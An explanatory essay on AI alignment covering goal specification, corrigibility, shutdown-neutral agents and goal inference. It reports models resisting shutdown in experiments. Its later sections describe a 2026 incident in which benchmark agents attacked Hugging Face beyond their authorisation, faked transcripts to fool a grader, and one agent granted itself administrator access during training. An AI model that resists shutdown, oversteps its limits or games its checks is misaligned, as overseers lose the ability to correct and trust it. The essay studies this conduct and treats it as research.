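Testing might not reveal the problem in time, because an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do what people ask while they can still replace it. Suppose a harmless AI behaves well in 99% of tests, and one that plans to stop obeying later behaves well in 98%. If developers think the two are equally likely, one good result raises the probability that theirs is harmless only from 50% to 50.3%. But Taylor points out that training keeps adjusting the AI's internals towards solving the training problems, which may make hidden goals less common than if training picked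 an AI at random from all those that behave well.

### Long tasks without long-term goals

AI systems already complete fairly long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

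These figures don't show how far ahead an AI's goals reach. A thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees for thirty years just by repeatedly comparing the current temperature with the target. An AI could similarly write a large program by checking what is missing, adding the next piece, and repeating. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites an experiment in which cells in the brains of mice tracked progress through a task, as evidence that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

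### Whether anyone can measure an AI's goals

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. They begin with a definition on which a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts its movements. If someone removes the cheese, every path is equally good, so a random walk fits the hypothesis as well as a search does. The researchers who proposed the definition exclude this case by ruling that nothing can be directed towards a result it can't affect. But suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, whether the mouse counts as affecting the result then depends on how researchers set up their model.

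A more practical difficulty is deciding how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, "Alice eats well for thirty years" and "Alice eats well until nobody can switch me off" might predict the same behaviour in the first year. Other agents also complicate the calculation. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

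Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal, because two networks can pursue the same goal by different means. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. To test whether looking inside works, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about other methods, because the classifier used only raw weights. The researchers who found chess concepts in AlphaZero looked at the network's activity instead.

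Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measurements show how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations, though they accept that the measurements can be useful in practice. If they are right, no measurement can settle whether an AI "really" is a long-horizon consequentialist. Developers can still ask narrower questions about its behaviour, such as whether it will give something up to avoid being shut down.

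### Carlsmith's objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that developers need to build the kind of AI that makes the goal so hard to state. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange drives that will lead to catastrophe once the systems become powerful. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which doesn't require long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue without limit.

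He thinks the most important thing for safety is that the AI rejects options such as deceiving its operators or seizing power. This is an attitude towards actions, like that of a person who won't steal even for a good cause. Suppose Alice's AI still has the crude rule that counts nutrients, under which confining her to a clinic scores 29.7 and the supply contract scores 28. If the AI refuses to confine anyone, it will sign the contract, even though its idea of eating well is as bad as before.

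The refusal only has to work in the dangerous situations that the AI actually meets, so it doesn't have to rest on exactly the human concept of confinement. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they misclassify some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. He also expects training on human text to help, because models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean long before developers finish training them. Evolution couldn't aim human motivation at genetic fitness in this way, since people had no such concept until recently. He grants that an AI can know what honesty is without caring about it.

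Carlsmith also grants that an AI with some long-term goal might look for the nearest plan its rules allow. If Alice's AI won't confine her, it might persuade her to enter the clinic voluntarily. If that plan scored 29, it would still beat the contract. His proposal doesn't ensure that safe behaviour will carry over to the first situation where a mistake would be catastrophic, either. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when they have strange drives, and would want to move quickly to some other arrangement.

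He disagrees with Taylor less than it first appears, because he makes an exception for long-term goals that follow from safely carrying out an instruction. An instruction to look after Alice for thirty years could produce such a goal. The AI would still need some idea of what she meant and of who "she" is, but mistakes would matter less because people could correct the AI when they noticed them.

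### Myopic tools

Designers could avoid long-term goals by using myopic agents, which optimize only for near-term results. Taylor thinks that language models trained to predict text tend to be myopic. If a model made a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict, its score on the current word would fall, and training would discourage the habit. She speculates that simple short-term optimizers might still do some long-term optimization above some level of capability. Her argument about language models doesn't cover reinforcement learning on long tasks.

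Suppose planting an orchard would reduce Alice's well-being by 1 unit a year for five years and then increase it by 3 units a year for twenty-five. The net gain is 75 − 5 = 70 units, but a tool that considers only the current year will never recommend planting. Alice can still decide on the orchard herself and use the tool to compare saplings or plan this week's digging. The long-term goal then stays in her head, where it is already expressed in her own concepts and "I" refers to Alice.

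This mostly avoids both problems, but Alice has to do the long-term planning. Taylor notes that dividing a long problem into short ones is part of the work people would have to do without AI, so myopic tools may not compete well with agents that plan for themselves. Alice could save effort by having another program score each step by how much it will improve her meals over thirty years. But that program would need a definition of good meals and a way to identify her, so both problems would return in the scoring rule.

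### Corrigible and low-impact agents

An AI could also plan far ahead under rules that limit the damage. A corrigible agent lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and a low-impact agent avoids unintended side effects. Taylor suggests a corrigible agent might want to be shut off in any world where people would want to shut it off, provided nobody had manipulated them. In 2023, she thought researchers had not made much progress on specifying such a goal.

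The rule is much shorter than a full account of what Alice values, but it refers to people, what they want and whether someone has manipulated them. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on human preferences. An AI that avoids shutdown by satisfying its user is doing its job, but one that avoids it by manipulating the user is resisting. In both cases, a camera would show a person leaving the switch alone. An AI that has to avoid side effects also needs to know which effects matter, since every action has some side effects, such as moving air.

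The word "operator" raises the indexical problem again, because it means the operator of this particular AI, who may not be the person at the keyboard. An assistance game doesn't remove this difficulty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that shutdown can be a special case of such a game, but the AI's payoff in the game depends on satisfying human preferences, so someone has to specify whose.

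Taylor expects both kinds of rules to make AI less effective. For example, a factory that was careful about the environment might avoid resource extraction methods that its competitors used. She adds that a well-functioning economy already discourages some harms, especially visible or illegal ones.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly AI systems would resist shutdown without special rules. The usual argument that they would resist is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an AI may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them. Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful. These replies assume that the AI cares somewhat about people's wishes. Someone would still have to give it that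 concern, although a rough version might be enough.

The experiments so far give some support to both sides. Thorstad discusses one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Some of the resistance therefore probably came from unclear instructions, and none of the problems gave a model a chance to do serious harm.

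### Thornley's POST-agents

Thornley proposes a simpler condition that doesn't mention human preferences. A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, and its length is the time until the agent is shut down. An agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

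Agents in the real world can't be sure how long they will run, so they choose between options with uncertain lengths. Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, implies a rule called *Neutrality+*. Take two options X and Y that could each lead to any length in the same finite set. The agent always chooses X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where *l* runs over the possible lengths and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length *l*. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves this probability out, so the agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down.

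Suppose an AI runs a canteen and cares only about how many good dinners it serves. It can let its operators shut it down, or use the ingredients for one dinner to bribe a guard:

| | Dinners if shut down after one day | Dinners if shut down after two days | Chance of shutdown after one day | Expected dinners | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 | 10 | 90% | 5.5 | 15 |
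| Bribe the guard | 4 | 9 | 10% | 8.5 | 13 |

An expected utility maximizer bribes the guard, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't, because the bribe leaves it with one fewer dinner whichever day shutdown comes. The agent can still plan ahead. It will give up one dinner today to serve three more tomorrow, because this means one fewer dinner if shutdown comes after one day but two more if it comes after two. It can also be reckless. If stolen ingredients would provide an extra dinner today, the agent will steal them even if the theft is almost certain to get it shut down. Thornley replies that its operators can then shut it down and retrain it.

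POST makes a badly stated goal less dangerous, though it doesn't help anyone state Alice's goal. An agent that wants only paperclips can satisfy POST and will still usually allow shutdown. Thornley admits exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the off switch, or one that builds a robot in advance to protect it if it gets good news. He expects such cases to cause little trouble, partly because the agent has no reason to spend extra resources hiding its actions.

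The designers still have to define shutdown. Thornley suggests treating it as the agent receiving a particular signal, which is much easier to specify than Alice's happiness. The definition is still indexical, because it concerns the agent's own shutdown. If one copy receives the signal while a thousand others keep running, the designers have to decide whether the agent has been shut down.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy POST in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent went through the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. The reward for a coin on run *i* was

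r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most an agent could collect in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice multiplies its next reward by 0.9 if it does so again, and by about 1.11 if it switches. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

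In 200 new grids, these agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the training algorithm, where 1 means an even choice between two lengths. They also scored 11% or 18% higher than conventionally trained agents at collecting the coins available in the length they had chosen. A language model trained the same way scored 0.96 for neutrality on new prompts.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Before training, the average probability of paying was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. The drop is substantial, but an agent that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never pay just to change when it was shut down.

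Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A conventional agent chooses the long run and gets 100, but a perfectly neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares its coins only with the most it could get in a run of the same length. They acknowledge the lower average, but say that agents which reliably choose the longer run are liable to resist shutdown. Alice's AI would likewise not spend money to keep itself running, even when she would want it to. Whether this loss of usefulness is acceptable depends on how likely the AI would otherwise be to resist shutdown when it matters.

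### Enhanced and simulated humans

Taylor prefers improving humans or building minds very like theirs. She discusses better tools, genetic enhancement, and computer simulations of human brains. An enhanced Alice would start with her own concepts and point of view, so nobody would have to write her goal in another agent's terms.

Taylor also thinks that capability and alignment go together for minds close to ours. For example, people with pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't bothered by it, which makes their values less typical and leaves them less able to look after themselves. She concedes that very different minds could be capable without sharing human values, so her argument supports only small changes. Enhancement may also shift people's values, and some tools, such as nuclear weapons, have made the world more dangerous.

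Both problems can return as the changes get larger. An enhanced Alice who comes to see the world very differently may have her own ontological crisis. If someone runs many copies of her, she will have to decide which of them "I" refers to. And if someone enhances Bob instead, he will get better at filling his own stomach, not Alice's. Taylor hopes that altruism would reduce such conflicts. She also counts it in favour of simulated humans that their own lives might matter morally, so satisfying their goals would benefit someone with human values.

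Simulating a whole brain accurately would be very difficult, and Taylor expects simpler economic agents, modelled on people but with fewer mental defects, to become useful sooner. Their designers would have to decide which human traits are defects, and a designer who removed boredom or grief might remove part of what people value.

### AI assistants that do philosophy

One of Taylor's commenters suggested that people could instead have AI assistants work out the missing theory. The commenter thought language models might be good at philosophy by default, since they learn from text that contains a lot of philosophical reasoning.

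The same commenter thought it risky to rely on this without first understanding what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works, and suspected that such reasoning might be especially hard for machine learning. Still, the commenter gave a more than 10% chance that AI would just turn out to be good at philosophy.

Taylor replied that AI tools would probably help much as human enhancement would. Because the tools learn from humans, she expected them to be better at tasks that need faster thought or fewer careless mistakes than at tasks that need a bigger brain. She also thought people would have more success if they knew what problem they were trying to solve. She said that much of what happens in philosophy departments has other explanations, such as making connections and getting funding, so she suggested studying the psychology and sociology of philosophy to find out what people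 are doing when they say they are solving its problems.

An assistant of this kind doesn't need a thirty-year goal about Alice. It could suggest how to find "eating well" in another AI's world model, or how to translate "my stomach", and people would decide whether to use its suggestions. They would have difficulty telling good suggestions from ones that only sound good.

Tests of AI systems as researchers have only partly addressed this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The study tested research on AI in general, not whether an AI can work out what a human goal refers to. The original researchers could also compare the results with their own work on the same questions, whereas nobody has yet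 worked out a theory of how to translate one agent's goals into another's terms.

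## Whether these two problems are the central ones

A theory for translating one agent's goals into another's terms would be most valuable if ontology and indexicality were the two biggest problems in aligning a long-horizon consequentialist. Taylor never ranked them that high, and other researchers put something else first. Christiano and colleagues called eliciting latent knowledge "central". Conitzer, whose concern is closer to the ontology problem, argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly whether or not it wanted to obey. The alternatives that differ most from Taylor's two problems are how to aim an AI at any goal at all and how to infer what people want from their behavior.

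### Pointing a mind at anything at all

Nate Soares thinks pointing a powerful mind at any goal at all is much harder than deciding which goal to point it at. He expects the first general AI systems to have a tangle of drives, with no single place inside them that holds the goal. Such an AI's eventual behavior would depend on how it resolved the conflicts between its drives when it reflected on them. For example, Alice's AI might come out of training with a concern for her meals, a liking for tidy schedules and a habit of pleasing graders, and then decide that the schedules were what it had cared about all along. Soares thinks that by the time an AI had settled on one goal, it would be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing that goal.

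Soares also reads the diamond maximizer differently. He takes the puzzle to be how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one goal, so he thinks people miss the point when they suggest training that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. One reader had thought the puzzle was about diamonds, arguing that with unlimited computing power it is simple to build an agent that maximizes *something* but hard to make it maximize diamond. AIXI supports the reader's view, because it has a clearly defined place for a goal, yet nobody can find the diamonds in its hypotheses. Solving Soares's problem could therefore leave ontology identification unsolved. Solving ontology identification would not be enough either, because programmers who could always find "diamond" in an AI's model would still have to make the AI plan for it.

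Much of ontology identification nonetheless belongs to Soares's problem of pointing an AI at a target. A mind aimed at anything beyond its own inputs needs a concept of that thing that survives changes in its world model, and it must distinguish the thing from a picture of it. This is hard for an AI meant to make diamonds, whatever people want the diamonds for. But deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, or a chimpanzee as a person, is part of choosing the target. Indexicality also involves both problems. Pointing the AI includes keeping its goal attached to Alice rather than to whoever has the keyboard. People must still choose what the AI should do when she and Bob both want the last meal. Neither ontology identification nor indexicality covers the further problem of the tangle of drives.

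Soares wrote this to clarify his view, not to argue for it. One commenter saw no strong reason to expect that an AI mostly inclined towards some goal would or wouldn't end up pursuing it. Soares replied that ordinary training would probably fail, but he thought one could be perhaps 90% confident in such a claim, not 99.9%. Another commenter thought the outcome depended on how much the AI valued simplicity when it examined itself. A strong preference for simplicity might turn habits that mostly produce diamond into a pure diamond maximizer. Without that preference, the AI might pursue a complicated mixture of goals and still make a lot of diamond. That would be a partial success with diamond, but a life that satisfied most of the AI's drives could still be one that Alice hated.

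A commenter argued that chess programs don't show that pointing an AI at a goal is easy, because they know only about chess. The hard part is building an AI that understands the whole world and still consistently cares only about chess.

Even if Soares is right about where the difficulty lies, it doesn't follow that researchers should work on it first. One reader thought it would be very dangerous to learn how to aim an AI before knowing a beneficial target, because people would try more and more ambitious goals until one went wrong. Another replied that developers could aim an AI at limited goals and use the time they gained.

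### Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

Designers could try having the AI learn Alice's goal from her instead of writing it down themselves. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes this plan, in which the AI observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and acts on them, perhaps asking questions along the way. In what Christiano calls the "easy" version, the AI has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. He thinks the problem is hard even then, because people don't always act in ways that get them what they want.

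Say that Alice always reaches for the saltiest food in the kitchen. At least three accounts of her fit this equally well:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving her should buy |
|---|---|---|
| The saltiest food | She picks what she wants | Crisps |
| Healthy food | She gives in to salt every time | Soup |
| Nothing in particular | She has a habit | Either |

All three accounts predict the same choice in every possible kitchen, so more data can't separate them. Preferring the simplest account would favour the one in the top row, which treats her weakness as a wish. Asking her helps only if the AI can already tell when people are honest with themselves, because her answers are also behaviour. To get any further, the AI needs an assumption about how people go wrong, which it can't derive from behaviour alone. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the researcher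 Rohin Shah, notes that programmers could specify exactly how people fall short of their goals, but nobody knows this either. Shah had tried to make a program learn people's goals and their typical mistakes together.

A commenter, probably Christiano, used this difficulty to argue against work on ontology identification. The comment uses his term for the problem and resembles his other writing on it. He was responding to a sketch of an AI that would learn human values, in which ontology identification helped to predict what a person would do with a better world model. He asked for a credible way to infer goals when the human and the AI share every concept. He couldn't see how solving ontology identification would help to find one, or how anyone would find one without dealing with ontology along the way.

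A full solution to goal inference might also have to solve ontology identification. Suppose Alice pays a medium to contact her grandmother's ghost. She makes this mistake because her world model contains something that doesn't exist, and a theory that could separate all her mistakes from her wishes would have to handle this one too. The sketch's author mostly agreed, but gave two reasons to keep working on ontology. Easy versions of the problem would help with concrete physical tasks that don't require learning anyone's values, and there were few promising ways to attack goal inference directly. The exchange still moved the author somewhat towards methods that use the AI's better predictions without examining its internal representation.

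The commenter went further and suggested that the easy problem probably has no well-defined answer, so developers should avoid any design that depends on solving it. The alternatives he knew of rely on predicting what people would do, and he expected them to avoid ontology identification too. An advantage of these designs is that developers can check a prediction of what Alice will do tomorrow, but not a claim about what she truly wants. However, when the AI understands a plan much better than Alice does, her predicted reaction is a poor guide to whether the plan is good for her.

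A third participant defended the study of ontology identification on different grounds, as one way to get a mathematical grip on intelligence in general.

The objection is strong against using ontology identification to recover values from behaviour, but it has little force against the diamond maximizer, whose programmers wrote the goal down themselves. Wentworth's pointers problem also remains, because he assumes a perfectly rational person and the AI still can't tell what her values refer to. So even with a complete theory of human error, the AI might not be able to tell what Alice's concepts correspond to in a better model, particularly where her choices never depended on the answer. Indexicality matters little to this dispute, because an AI that has learned that Alice wants food in her own stomach has already done most of the translation of her indexical goal.

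### Understanding a goal, pursuing it and keeping it

Most of these arguments predate language models that can explain what "eating well" means. Given a description of the clinic and the feeding tube, a current language model can explain why Alice wouldn't want them. It also interprets "I" in her message as Alice. In 2023, Matthew Barnett cited abilities like these to argue that stating human values had turned out to be easier than many alignment researchers had feared.

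He seems to be right about ordinary cases, which makes both of Taylor's problems less central for systems that learn from human text. But an AI can understand a concept without making it the target of its plans. Even if it does, it can still go wrong when it searches hard enough for plans that score well.

That last failure can happen even with a very good judge. Suppose Alice's AI uses a language model to score its plans, and the model wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in 10,000. If Alice submits a single plan, the risk of this error is 0.01%. If the AI searches through 100,000 plans using the same model, with the same understanding of eating well, it will find about ten such errors on average. The chance of finding none is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%. Unless good plans also get top marks, the AI will almost certainly choose one of these bad plans.

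An experiment needs careful design to distinguish whether a model fails to understand an instruction or understands it but doesn't follow it. When Grok 4 resisted shutdown despite being told to allow it, it may have understood the instruction and given it little weight, or it may not have known which of its instructions took priority. An incident in July 2026 gives clearer evidence because the agents wrote down what they thought their limits were.

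### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent started the agents' main message board inside a system for installing software, and that about 1,200 agents came to use it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

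Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often said in their reasoning that the attack was unintended, and found no case where one concluded that it was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts don't support Fortune's July report (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

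The agents could also draw fairly fine distinctions. One asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. One agent refused to join the attack at all. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. A handful considered alerting a human, and none tried. (For the question of what agents understood, Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the examples are more reliable than any estimate of how common they were.)

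The agents mainly pursued a passing score. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were more interested in how the test was scored. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The agents had already worked out how to calculate their flags, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fake the evidence. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

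The agents were therefore wrong about the scorer but understood what their developers wanted, since they were trying to fool a check for the intended method. An agent that wanted to exploit the specified weakness would have had no use for a fake transcript of doing so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

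Self-reference seems to have affected how the attack spread more than why it began. Agents easily worked out who "the user" was, but they often spoke of "we", and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This looks like the broad sense of self that Meinke expects from training with sub-agents. It could also be a habit of cooperation, and OpenAI thinks the improvised communication came from training agents to work together through an approved tool. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Another agent removed an experiment that would have helped the group when it judged the risk to its own task too high.

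Training had also weakened the agents' adherence to limits they understood. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, using an interface that had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and earned a reward. In one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want unexpected shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw.

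The failure to state the goal here was in the grading. Like the rule that counts nutrients, the grader checked the result and ignored how the agent got it. Rewarding agents this way plausibly taught them to give the limits little weight, although neither investigation measured how much of the July attack this explains. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Those changes presumably didn't teach the models a new concept of what was out of bounds. They may have given the existing concept more weight, though the different software may also have left fewer opportunities to compromise infrastructure.

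The incident was therefore mostly a failure of motivation. It also fits Soares's picture of a tangle of drives, since the same group of agents could refuse to send a misleading email but keep breaking into servers. The incident is weak evidence about ontology identification, because these models learned most of their concepts from people. Taylor expected that problem to appear in later systems with better concepts than ours.

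### What each position expects to go wrong first

The rankings disagree most usefully about what people should watch for. For an AI that looks after Alice, they suggest different early failures:

| Problem ranked first | What goes wrong first |
|---|---|
| Ontology identification | The AI improves its world model, and "eating well" comes to refer to something she doesn't care about |
| Indexicality | The AI serves the wrong person, such as whoever is at her keyboard |
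| Pointing a mind at anything (Soares) | The AI reflects on its conflicting drives and settles on a goal that nobody chose |
| Inferring goals from imperfect people | The AI takes her weaknesses for wishes and fills the kitchen with crisps |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A harmful plan looks good to the people checking it, and the AI doesn't tell them otherwise |
| Motivation, if stating the goal is now easy | The AI knows what she means but pursues a high score |

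The July attack most resembles the last row, but it came close to the one above it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The investigators could still determine the agents' goals because the agents wrote their plans in their reasoning and showed little interest in disguising it.
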